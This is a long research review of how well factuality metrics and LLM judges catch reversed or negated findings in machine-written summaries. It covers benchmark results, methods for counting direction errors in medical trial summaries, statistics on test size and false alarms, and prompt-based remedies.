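Some metrics are models that developers trained specifically to find unfaithful summaries. FactCC learned from altered sentences. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, the paper that introduced it, describes how a program made false examples by swapping names, numbers and pronouns and by adding or removing "not". AlignScore learned from a mixture of tasks, including entailment and question answering. MiniCheck learned from artificial factual errors. Its 770-million-parameter version matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark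 at about 1/400 of the cost, according to Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*

Training a checker to recognize "not" doesn't train it to recognize antonyms. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) tested this in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* by replacing verbs and adjectives in summary sentences with their opposites. They ran six metrics on the altered sentences: FactCC, FEQA, three entailment models, and DAE, which checks each grammatical relation in a sentence separately. The table gives the range across three sets of machine-written news summaries.

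| Metric | Antonym swaps caught |
|---|---|
| Entailment model based on RoBERTa | 17–48% |
| Entailment model based on ELECTRA | 20–46% |
| Entailment model based on BERT | 17–34% |
| FEQA | 21–33% |
| DAE | 8–24% |
| FactCC | 13–22% |

All six metrics missed more than half of the swaps in each of the three sets. FactCC was the most accurate of them on the unaltered summaries but among the worst at detecting swaps.

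FactCC also accepted a real reversal in a model-written summary. The source reported that a Japanese court had halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors, but the summary stated that the court had ordered the restart.

Chen and colleagues retrained FactCC on about half of its original examples, with and without 34,912 extra examples altered in the ways they were testing. The extra examples raised the share of antonym swaps it caught from 9–16% to about 80%, while its accuracy on unaltered summaries stayed about the same or improved slightly. But the same rules produced both the extra training examples and the test examples, so the result doesn't show that the retrained checker would catch reversals that arise naturally.

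The second requirement matters because a metric can catch more reversed claims simply by rejecting more claims of every kind. On sentences from human-written summaries, which reword the articles much more heavily, the original FactCC caught 63% of the antonym swaps, compared with 13% to 22% on the less reworded sentences. But it also rejected 59% of the same kind of sentences before anyone altered them. If those sentences were all correct, as the test assumes, FactCC was mostly reacting to unfamiliar wording.

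### Ranking two versions or judging one

Some tests check whether a metric scores a correct summary above an altered version of it. Others check whether the metric can classify a single summary as right or wrong, which is much harder.

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) measured both on 889 minimal pairs of news summaries, each made up of a correct summary and a version into which a person had introduced one error. The category closest to reversals is wrong verbs based on information in the article, although many of these are not reversals. The main task has 116 pairs in this category. The table gives the results for seven of the 12 metrics. The last column is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 50%.

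| Metric | Altered version scored lower than its original | Random correct summary scored above random wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 55.2% |
| QAFactEval | 79.3% | 66.7% |
| QuestEval | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| SummaC | 61.2% | 53.4% |
| ROUGE-2 | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| FactCC | 49.1% | 50.1% |

BARTScore estimates how likely a language model would be to write the summary, given the article. When two summaries were identical except for one wrong verb, it almost always scored the correct one higher, but it was poor at telling correct summaries from wrong ones in general. This is probably because the score depends on many things besides accuracy, and one wrong verb changes it less than the other differences between summaries do.

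Anyone checking a real summary has no corrected version to compare it with, so the last column matters more in practice. Its figures may slightly understate the metrics' performance, because some of the original summaries also contained errors.

Automatic metrics can fail to penalize even an obvious reversal. In a summary of a football story, changing "homegrown" players to "foreign" raised the summary's FactCC score. In a summary of another story, changing "urged" to "discouraged" lowered the score on all 12 metrics.

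### "Not" is easier to catch than an antonym

*SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful comparison of the two kinds of reversal. The benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries from ten fields, including research papers and company earnings calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo made small edits, and annotators decided whether each one had introduced an error.

That human check matters because models don't always make the edits they are asked for. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes machine-made errors that changed nothing of substance in radiology reports. One supposed negation only replaced "In comparison with" with "Compared with". A metric should ignore this edit, but without the human check, the test would count that as a missed reversal.

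Laban and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong summaries a system flags and the share of correct ones it accepts. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | Inserted negation | Antonym swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 70.6% |
| QAFactEval | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| SummaC | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| DAE | 53.9% | 53.0% |
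| Average of all 13 systems | 69.7% | 62.9% |

The catch rates differ by more than the scores do, because half of each score comes from accepting correct summaries. GPT-4's 92.7% for inserted negations is the average of the share of correct summaries it accepted and the share of edited summaries it caught. Neither share can exceed 100%, so both must be at least 85.4%. If the correct summaries were the same for both kinds of edit, GPT-4 caught between 85% and 100% of the inserted negations but only 63% to 77% of the antonym swaps.

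Another reason these figures are approximate is that many summaries contained more than one kind of edit, and GPT-4 itself assigned the labels for each kind. Still, every system tested did better on negation than on antonyms, though some by only a fraction of a point.

An inserted "not" may be easier to catch than an antonym swap because it stands out. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that one model seemed to treat negation as a sign of falsehood, and a checker with the same bias would do well on inserted negations without comparing the claim with the source. Antonym swaps are a better test of whether a system makes that comparison.

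GPT-4 scored 88.0% on the earnings calls across all kinds of error, compared with an estimated 95.4% for people. On research papers, GPT-4 scored 82.4% and people scored an estimated 89.3%.

### Harmless negation

A metric that catches reversals is of little use if it also rejects accurate rewording. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared how metrics' scores changed after corrections and after harmless rewrites. For the corrections, they used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. For the rewrites, they had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing the meaning, for instance by paraphrasing, simplifying or adding an equivalent negation. A good metric's score would rise after a correction and stay about the same after a harmless rewrite.

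Of the six metrics tested, only an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits. QuestEval and a version of SummaC did not score corrected summaries meaningfully higher. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck responded to corrections, but some harmless edits changed their scores as much or more. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised its score as much as correcting the error did.

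MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed a lot, often falling, when a rewrite added negation but kept the meaning the same. One such rewrite changed a statement that an author had been mistaken about the day of a test to say that the author didn't realize the test was not on that day. GPT-4o mini's scores also changed, but much less.

Ramprasad and Wallace also sorted summaries by how well surface features, such as shared words, predicted whether they were faithful. All six metrics did worse when these features were misleading. They usually are misleading for a reversed summary, because nearly all its words match the source.

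In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) extended the harmless edits to long documents: science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. Most metrics can't process such long texts at once, so the researchers retrieved the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, scored the sentence against each passage and kept the highest score.

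All six metrics in their test reacted to at least some of the harmless edits:

- UniEval handled equivalent negations badly in all three collections.
- MiniCheck's scores were otherwise very stable, but negation caused it trouble, especially in the court judgments.
- AlignScore's scores fell sharply in the court judgments after negation, paraphrasing or shortening.
- Two versions of SummaC showed moderate changes after negation, mainly in the stories and judgments.
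- BARTScore was fairly steady on the stories and papers but fell after nearly every kind of edit to the judgments.

The metrics were also less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the document. A research paper's main conclusion is often such a sentence, because the abstract, results and discussion all restate it.

None of these edits reversed a claim, so the test covers only the second requirement, and a metric could get a perfect result by giving every summary the same score.

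### What an LLM judge needs to see

Like a human reader, an LLM judge can't recognize a plausible reversal from the summary alone. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labeled claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Supplying the source made far more difference than using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much.

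One of their examples is similar to a null error. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that the passages it had found didn't contain enough information to tell, although one of them gave a price range. A judge given only the answer approved it all three times. The same judge rejected the answer when it was also given the passages.

On one set of tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text. But a reference summary is a poor substitute for the source. On news articles, a judge with only a correct reference did no better than one with neither the reference nor the article. Giving the judge the reference as well as the article removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought. This is probably because two good summaries include different facts,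 so a judge may treat a true statement as an error if the reference doesn't contain it.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a small entailment model as a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge. It found about as many errors as the judge when the text stayed close to its source, but on summaries, which reword more, its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely above chance. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds set in advance. Still, judges did much better when they could see the source, and the advantage appeared with all three.

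### When the judge disagrees with the source

An LLM judge may also rely on its prior knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4o mini score summaries of Wikipedia articles and of altered versions that presented false claims as true. Each text had one summary that matched it and one that didn't. For the altered articles, the matching summary was false, while the other was true but contradicted the article. A summarizer that corrected its source without saying so would produce the second kind of summary.

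GPT-4o mini scored the unfaithful summary higher than the faithful one in 3.1% of cases when the article was altered, compared with 0.2% when it was genuine. It still ranked most pairs correctly, but the average gap between the two summaries' scores narrowed. The narrower gap could matter more in practice than the added ranking errors, because a judge usually has to grade one summary without seeing a faithful alternative.

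This is a particular concern when the summarizer and the judge have learned similar things, because what led the summarizer to reverse a claim may also lead the judge to approve the reversal. The experiment used one small model and mostly replaced details rather than reversing effects, so it can't show how often this would happen with research papers.

### How well do current judges catch reversals?

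GPT-4's scores on *SUMMEDITS* probably no longer reflect how well good judge models perform. Newer models were nearly always right about altered financial news when they could see the originals, and the judge that Zahraei and colleagues used to find silent inversions almost always agreed with human annotators. Both tests used short texts, though, and a reversed sentence in a summary of a long trial report would be harder to find.

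Recent work on clinical notes suggests that reversals are among the easier errors for judges to catch, because they leave a false statement to check. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues measured how often eight judge designs scored a note with one planted error below the correct version, with 50% expected by chance. The designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was omitted.

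The first group would include a false "no chest pain", but also an invented symptom or a wrong dose. Fox and colleagues pool 95 additions with 107 alterations, so their result doesn't show how often metrics catch reversals. The result also comes from ranking pairs, which was much easier in *BUMP* than judging a single text.

In 2025 experiments, Gharsallah and colleagues took correct answers to questions and had a model add more errors in four steps. Metrics that first split the answer into single claims tracked the decline better than judges that graded the whole answer at once. This plausibly applies to reversals, since one wrong claim is easy to overlook in an otherwise accurate text. However, the experiments tested answers rather than summaries, and most of the errors in the printed example concern names, dates and similar details.

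Asking for a general opinion may also make a judge too lenient about milder distortions. *FACTWASH* (2026) studied AI systems that store notes for later use and sometimes turn hearsay into fact by dropping phrases such as "rumor has it". The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 whether a stored note would mislead a later reader. On notes from a real system, the judge missed 14 of the 20 notes that a person had flagged, and the stronger model missed fewer but still missed some. The judge's explanations often gave the survival of the "core fact" as the reason for approving a note.

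A judge that checks only whether a summary gets the core fact right should still catch a reversal, because a reversal changes that fact. It would miss a change from "may reduce relapse" to "reduces relapse", and perhaps some null errors. The researchers tried only one set of instructions for the judge, and a judge told to look for lost uncertainty might have done better.

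## How can reversals be counted directly, and do current benchmarks do it?

Counting reversals directly means recording the direction of each finding in the source and in the summary, then comparing the two. Researchers who did this by hand for reviews of medical trials found a few true reversals among many errors about null results. Two leading public leaderboards, FACTS Grounding and Vectara's, don't report direction errors separately. A benchmark that did so would need hundreds of findings or more, because reversals are rare.

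### Turning findings into records

A finding about a treatment has four parts: the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the direction. Wallace, in *Evaluating AI systems*, gives the example of patients whose headaches lasted about as long on aspirin as on placebo but hurt less. A program can turn that sentence into two records:

| Treatment | Comparison | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
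| Aspirin | Placebo | Duration of headache | No significant difference |
| Aspirin | Placebo | Pain | Significantly reduced |

The program does the same for the summary, matches records that share the first three parts, and compares the fourth. For pain, "significantly increased" would be a reversal, and "no significant difference" would be a null error.

The three direction labels come from Evidence Inference, a dataset that Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues built from 2,419 articles and described in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019). Doctors wrote 10,137 questions, each naming a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, and other doctors answered each one from the full article. The answer was "no significant difference" for 44% of the questions, "significantly increased" for 32% and "significantly decreased" for 24%.

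One label per article would not be enough, because 67% of the articles had questions with different answers. For example, in one trial, the drug infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with placebo, but patients who took it used significantly more painkillers.

Doctors needed practice to label direction consistently. In a pilot with 93 questions, agreement among three doctors was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.84 after Lehman and colleagues gave them feedback and let them revise their answers. Agreement on 113 new questions was 0.75.

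### ΔEI, an automatic score for direction

DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *MS2*, used these labels to score summaries automatically. They trained two models, BART and LED, to write a systematic review's conclusion from the abstracts of the studies the review cites. They then compared the result with the reviewers' own conclusion.

For each treatment *i* and outcome *j*, a classifier estimates the probability that a text reports an increase, a decrease or no change. Call these three probabilities *P*ᵢⱼ for the reference and *Q*ᵢⱼ for the model's summary. The score, ΔEI, is the average distance between them:

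ΔEI = average over all pairs (*i*, *j*) of JSD(*P*ᵢⱼ, *Q*ᵢⱼ)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It compares each set with their midpoint, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = √[½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)]

Suppose the classifier is certain that the reference reports an increase, so *P* = (1, 0, 0), and certain that the summary reports a decrease, so *Q* = (0, 1, 0). The midpoint is (½, ½, 0), each sum equals ln 2, and the distance is √(ln 2), or about 0.83. If the summary reports no change instead, *Q* is (0, 0, 1) and the distance is the same. ΔEI therefore penalizes a null error as heavily as a reversal, and the final score doesn't show which occurred.

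ΔEI also tracked direction poorly. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human labels on 597 summaries from six systems. Lower ΔEI is better, so it should correlate strongly and negatively with agreement on direction, but the correlation was only −0.06. The system with the best ΔEI came last on direction in the human labels, and the system that was best on direction came fifth on ΔEI. Two annotators who labeled the same summaries agreed on the direction 90% of the time, so the main difficulty was automating the judgment.

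### Counting by hand

DeYoung and colleagues also had people label 150 summaries and their references. They dropped 17 cases in which the reference made no statement about whether the treatment worked, which left 133.

| Model's summary | Reference: positive effect | Reference: no effect | Reference: negative effect | Reference: insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect | 56 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
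| No effect | 13 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Negative effect | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Insufficient evidence | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Unusable | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The summary agreed with the reference in 67 cases, about half. Of the 66 disagreements, only one was a true reversal, in which a negative effect became positive. In another 17, the summary confused an effect with no effect, and in 21 it reported an effect where the evidence was insufficient. One could use the same data to report that the model got the direction wrong half the time or that it reversed fewer than 1% of conclusions.

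In *The patient is more dead than alive*, Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022) checked 100 summaries from each of the same two models, using labels based on benefit instead of increase and decrease. In one case, the model wrote that a form of breathing support was associated with "an improvement in mortality", while the reference reported that it reduced mortality. A classifier could label "improvement" as an increase and "reducing" as a decrease, although both texts mean that fewer patients died. Labeling benefit avoids this problem because it accounts for whether a change in the outcome is good or bad.

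BART's summaries had the right direction in 77% of cases and LED's in 75%, leaving out cases in which either text drew no conclusion. The paper also breaks the results down by type, with percentages that fit 62 summaries for BART and 55 for LED:

| | BART | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 4 (6%) | 2 (4%) |
| No effect presented as positive | 9 (15%) | 14 (25%) |
| Effect presented as no effect | 0 | 0 |

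The breakdown implies accuracies of 79% and 71%, slightly different from the headline figures. Either way, the models hardly did better than a program that always wrote "positive", which would have been right in 76% of BART's cases and 73% of LED's. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on the most common answer. The models' high accuracy on direction came from the large share of positive findings in the test.

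These error rates come from models far weaker than current ones. Like the MedEvidence scores, they measure agreement with the reviewers, not faithfulness to the studies. According to the classifier that DeYoung and colleagues used, only 54% of the findings in individual studies had the same direction as the review's finding.

### Extractors get signs wrong too

An automatic count of reversals is only as accurate as the program that extracts the records. In *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs*, Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues (2023) trained the language model Flan-T5 to extract records from trial abstracts. In about 12.3% of the model's records, the treatment, comparison and outcome matched the doctors' record but the direction did not.

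Many of these mismatches were harmless, so the rate of sign errors is lower than one record in eight. In some, the model had swapped the treatment and the comparison and correctly reversed the direction to match. In others, it had reworded the outcome. For example, doctors recorded that the diabetes drug canagliflozin "significantly decreased" body weight, while the model recorded that it "significantly increased" body weight reduction. Both describe the same result, because the model reversed both the outcome and the direction.

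A program that compares only the direction labels would still count these cases as reversals. Suppose it applied the same extractor to a source and to a perfectly faithful summary, and each record independently had a 12.3% chance of such a flip. Exactly one of the two records would be flipped in 2 × 0.123 × 0.877, or about 22%, of comparisons, and the program would report each of these as a reversal when there was none. To avoid this, it has to put the same group first and word the outcome the same way in both records before comparing them.

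Matching the outcomes too loosely causes false alarms as well. In one trial, patients whose fluids were restricted during brain surgery spent less time in intensive care, but their total hospital stay was not significantly shorter. If a program treats both outcomes as "length of stay", it will find a contradiction between two correct statements.

Newer models also confuse predictors with outcomes. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, had GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL extract statistical results from 52 papers in five fields. Of 4,430 wrong entries in tasks that required pairing variables, 688 (15.5%) named the right two variables but swapped the predictor and the outcome. The models often seemed to assign the roles by the order in which the variables appeared.

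These errors were in the roles assigned to variables, not in the sign of the effect. Swapping the variables in a simple correlation leaves its sign unchanged, but swapping a drug and a placebo reverses the conclusion about which worked better. In a separate count of 2,403 wrong entries, 21.6% paired the right variables with a method, effect size or condition from a different analysis in the same paper. Such an entry can get the direction wrong if the two analyses had results in opposite directions.

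On the hardest task, which required getting the variables, method, conditions and effect size all right, both models had an F1 score of 0.00. Tan and D'Souza also report that the models found between 32% and 45% of the correct entries on this task, depending on how many results a paper contained. The zero F1 score is hard to reconcile with those percentages unless they come from different counting rules, so it is weak evidence that the models can't do the task at all.

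Asking a model to check the records may not solve the problem. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) reports a test in which researchers swapped two columns and some rows in a table of data extracted from papers, then had a model check it. The model missed all 40 affected cells and cited page numbers as support for the wrong entries. The test was small, but it shows that a checker can confirm that a value appears in a paper without noticing that it belongs to something else.

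Some classifiers have difficulty even with the simpler task of detecting whether a text reports a significant effect. Wallace describes one whose answers matched the significance of the pooled result for 68.6% of the summaries in Cochrane reviews. Only about a third of the reviews had a significant effect, so always answering "no" would have scored about the same.

### What the leaderboards report

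FACTS Grounding is Google's test of whether a model's answers stay within a document it is given. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Each judge passes or fails the whole response, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. A model's score is the average share of responses that pass, after a further check that they answer the question. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 69.0%.

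One of the published prompts asks for a summary of a study comparing pregnancy complications in women over 40 and younger women. A response that swapped the two groups should fail, as should one that named the wrong hospital, and the leaderboard would record both failures identically.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had rated, and the published percentages imply these counts:

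| Judge | Bad responses it failed | Good responses it failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |

More than half of each judge's fails were therefore false alarms. Anyone looking for reversals by reading the failed responses would have to read many good ones and would miss the reversals that the judges passed.

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard based on summaries of more than 7,700 articles. Its detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated. The company breaks down the share of hallucinated summaries by the subject, complexity and length of the article, but not by type of error. When the current version launched, the rate was 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates don't show whether Gemini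 3 Pro, the more capable model, was adding harmless background information or reversing findings.

Some benchmarks sort errors by type but have no category for direction. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) uses four types: material from outside the article, wrong entities, wrong relations, and sentences that contradict the source. A reversal could fit any of the last three. Writing "increased" for "decreased" is a wrong relation, swapping the drug and the placebo is a wrong entity, and either could make the sentence contradict the source.

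*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used similar categories for summaries of book-length texts. It found that 95% of the errors were additions and only 5% misrepresented the source. Contradictory sentences made up 1% of that 5%, or one error in 2,000, and the paper concludes that models rarely contradict the source completely. But wrong relations made up 54% of the same 5%, and some of those could be reversals. The figures suggest that reversals were at most one error in 20, though the summaries were of books, which contain few effect estimates.

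The medical benchmarks RWESummary and MedEvidence come closer to a direct count. RWESummary scores direction separately but counts reversals together with null errors. MedEvidence has fixed answers that distinguish the two kinds of error, but it doesn't test summary writing.

### How averages hide reversals

Scoring each claim separately gives more detail than a pass or fail, but the average can still hide a reversal. A ten-claim summary with one reversed claim scores 0.90, the same as a ten-claim summary with one wrong date.

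The effect on a model's overall score is smaller still. Suppose one model reverses one claim in every 25 summaries, each with ten claims, and makes no other errors. Its average score is 0.996. A second model reverses no claims but gets one date wrong in every 20 summaries, so it scores 0.995 and ranks below the first. A benchmark can fix this by reporting the number of reversals beside the average.

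### How many findings a test needs

A test that finds no reversals doesn't prove that the model never makes them. If the true rate is *p* and the findings are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* findings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural log of 0.05 is very close to −3.

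| Findings checked, none reversed | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 700 | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

RWESummary has 13 studies. If a model summarized all 13 without a reversal, its true reversal rate could still be as high as one summary in five. It would take about 700 findings to rule out rates above 0.43%, the share of sentences with negation errors in GPT-4's clinical notes.

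Comparing two models takes many more findings. A test would need about 5,800 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 0.4% and 0.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Only findings with a direction count toward these totals, because a sentence that gives the number of patients, for example, can't be reversed. Twenty findings from one trial also provide less information than twenty from different trials, because a model that confuses the groups once may do so throughout.

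### Why most alarms would be false

A benchmark of this size would probably rely on an automatic checker. Suppose the checker catches 90% of reversals (its sensitivity) and correctly accepts 95% of sound sentences (its specificity), and 0.43% of sentences are reversed. In 10,000 sentences, the results would be:

| | Sentences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 43 | 39 |
| Sound | 9,957 | 498 |
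| Total | 10,000 | 537 |

Only 39 of the 537 alarms, about 7%, would be right. A benchmark that reported the share of flagged sentences as the reversal rate would give 5.4%, more than 12 times the true figure. For half of the alarms to be right, the checker would need a specificity of about 99.6%.

Statisticians can correct the estimate if they know how often the checker errs. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of flagged sentences, then divide by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Here that gives (0.0537 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 0.43%. But when reversals are rare, small mistakes in the assumed error rates can change the result greatly. If the specificity were 94.5% but the researchers assumed 95%, they would estimate about 1.0%, more than double the true rate.

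Having people read every flagged sentence is safer. They would read 537 sentences instead of 10,000 and find 39 of the 43 reversals. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged sentences to check that the 90% sensitivity holds for this kind of text.

### What a sound test would look like

A better test would start with real trial reports and make a mirrored version of each by swapping the two groups' results wherever they appear, including in the text, tables and conclusions. A third version would give both groups similar results. This invented example has 1,000 people in each group:

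| Version | Strokes on the drug | Strokes on placebo | Correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 70 | The drug reduced strokes |
| Mirrored | 70 | 40 | The drug increased strokes |
| Null | 54 | 56 | No clear difference |

The three versions have the same topic and nearly the same wording, so if a model reverses one more often than another, the likely reason is the difference in results. The reports should be newer than the model's training data, since a model trained on the original report might repeat its result. People should also check that each altered report is consistent, because a leftover sentence about the drug's benefits would make the correct summary unclear.

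Mirroring also helps test the effect of expectations. If the drug usually prevents strokes, the original result is expected and the mirrored one is surprising. The test should include topics where the expected result is bad, such as bleeding with a blood thinner. Otherwise, a model that favors expected results would look the same as one that favors good news. Researchers could measure expectations by asking people, or the model itself, to predict each result from a description of the trial.

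People who don't know which version a summary came from would then record its treatment, comparison, outcome and direction, and work out the verdict. They would enter reversals and null errors in separate columns. Some texts should be accurate but reworded, such as "strokes were more common on placebo", and others should contain planted reversals, to show how often the readers, or an automatic checker, raise false alarms or miss errors.

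The last step is to test whether a model makes reversals in one direction more often than the other. Each report appears in both directions, so there are equal numbers of benefits and harms, and researchers can compare the counts of reversals directly. If the model had no bias, each reversal would be as likely to turn a harm into a benefit as the opposite. Five reversals would then all go the same way 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time, so at least six are needed to show a bias at the 5% level. At a reversal rate of 0.43%, it would take about 1,400 findings to produce six reversals, and more would be needed if they didn't all go the same way.

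The same calculation applies to surprising and expected results. Null errors must still be compared by rate, because two of every three reports have an effect.

Measuring how often a model reverses findings in ordinary use requires a separate count on unaltered reports, using the same labels. The altered reports can't provide this rate because half of the reports with an effect would have mirrored results, many of them implausible.

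## What makes reversals less frequent?

Telling a model to report only what the document states prevents most reversals in some models but makes no difference in at least one. For most other remedies, researchers have measured only broader effects, such as the total number of hallucinations or how many investment decisions changed. Programs that compute the direction from the source's numbers could catch many reversals but are largely untested.

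| Remedy | Source | Without it | With it | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to report only what the document states | Zahraei and colleagues | 8.7% | 0.6% | Silent inversions by GPT-4o |
| Rewritten prompt for clinical notes | Asgari and colleagues | 4 | 1 | Major hallucinations in 25 notes |
| Listing facts before writing the note | Asgari and colleagues | 4 | 25 | Major hallucinations in 25 notes |
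| Looking for spin before rating a treatment | Yun and colleagues | 3.38 | 1.14 | Points that spin adds to the rating |
| Instruction to keep qualifiers | Lee and colleagues | 31.5% | 21.2% | Decision flips on company filings |
| Checking two summaries against the source | Lee and colleagues | 31.5% | 19.5% | Decision flips on company filings |
| Preference training that favors faithful summaries | Zahraei and colleagues | 21.6 | 10.7 | Points between faithful reporting of accepted and rejected claims |
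| Training on negated questions | Yoon and colleagues | 46.9% | 85.0% | Negated questions for which the model changes its answer |

Only the first row counts reversals separately.

### Instructions

The instruction in the first row tells the model not to add knowledge, opinions or judgments about whether a claim is true. Zahraei and colleagues tried it on 15 model checkpoints, using their artificial documents with claims that the models reject. The share of faithful summaries rose by a median of 8.8 percentage points. Zahraei and colleagues report that five checkpoints got worse, but their detailed results show that four did and one stayed the same.

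The paper also sorts the responses by type, which makes it possible to follow silent inversions alone:

| Model | Silent inversions, plain prompt | Silent inversions, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-3 7B (final version) | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-3 32B (after preference training) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Tulu-3 70B (after preference training) | 14.6% | 5.7% |
| Tulu-3 8B (after preference training) | 15.7% | 12.7% |
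| Tulu-3 8B (final version) | 17.2% | 17.7% |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since the instruction worked well on OLMo-3 7B and not at all on the final Tulu-3 8B. Anyone relying on such an instruction would need to test it on the model they use. The documents were extreme cases, so the effect on summaries of real papers is unknown.

With the instruction, Gemma 3 12B's share of faithful summaries of stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. The model had often added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful, but the instruction forbids such notes. Allowing a clearly separate note might prevent this drop.

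Asgari and colleagues changed many parts of their prompt for clinical notes at once. They told GPT-4 to include all important negations, such as the absence of fever, and to always record whether the patient had drug allergies. They also let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown" and changed the note's template and style. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations also fell. The results don't show which change helped or whether any of the hallucinations that disappeared were negation errors.

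The drop from four major hallucinations to one could also be luck. If each of the five were equally likely to appear in either set of notes, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time.

An instruction to record negations mainly prevents omissions. It may even introduce reversals, because each additional "no" could deny something the patient confirmed. The "unknown" option should reduce this risk, since the model no longer has to choose between yes and no when the transcript doesn't make the answer clear.

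The notes were much worse when GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. Minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 29 and major omissions from 24 to 47, alongside the jump in major hallucinations. These increases are too large to be due to chance. One possible reason is that a list of facts leaves out the surrounding conversation. A "no" means little without the question, and a treatment that the doctor suggests and then withdraws may be listed as a fact.

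General requests for accuracy can backfire too. Peters and Chin-Yee found that such requests increased exaggeration, but they didn't test whether reversals also became more common.

A more specific request worked better against spin. Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt that asked models to rate a treatment's benefit. Telling each model whether it had earlier detected spin in the abstract reduced the average effect of spin from 3.38 points to 2.59. Telling it whether the abstract actually contained spin reduced the effect to 1.94. Asking the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment, all in one prompt, worked best. This reduced the effect to 1.14 points, not far above the clinicians' 0.71.

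A smaller effect doesn't prove that the models judged the evidence better, because a model could lower its rating whenever it suspected spin. For the trial of an addition to colposcopy, GPT-4o Mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the other version. The experiment tested ratings, not summaries, so it doesn't show whether a summarizer that looked for spin first would stop repeating claims such as "at least as effective".

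### Keeping context and comparing summaries

In their prompt for financial summaries, Lee and colleagues tell the model to keep the context needed to interpret a figure, such as last year's result, the company's forecast or an offsetting problem. Even rereading the full filing flips 7.0% of decisions, and the prompt removed about two-fifths of the flips above that level. On earnings calls, flips fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be chance.

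The prompt also included an instruction to preserve the source's direction and confidence, and a note that another model would use the bullets to make a "bear", "neutral" or "bull" judgment. Some of the improvement may come from this hint about the test. A summarizer in ordinary use often has no information about what decision its reader will make.

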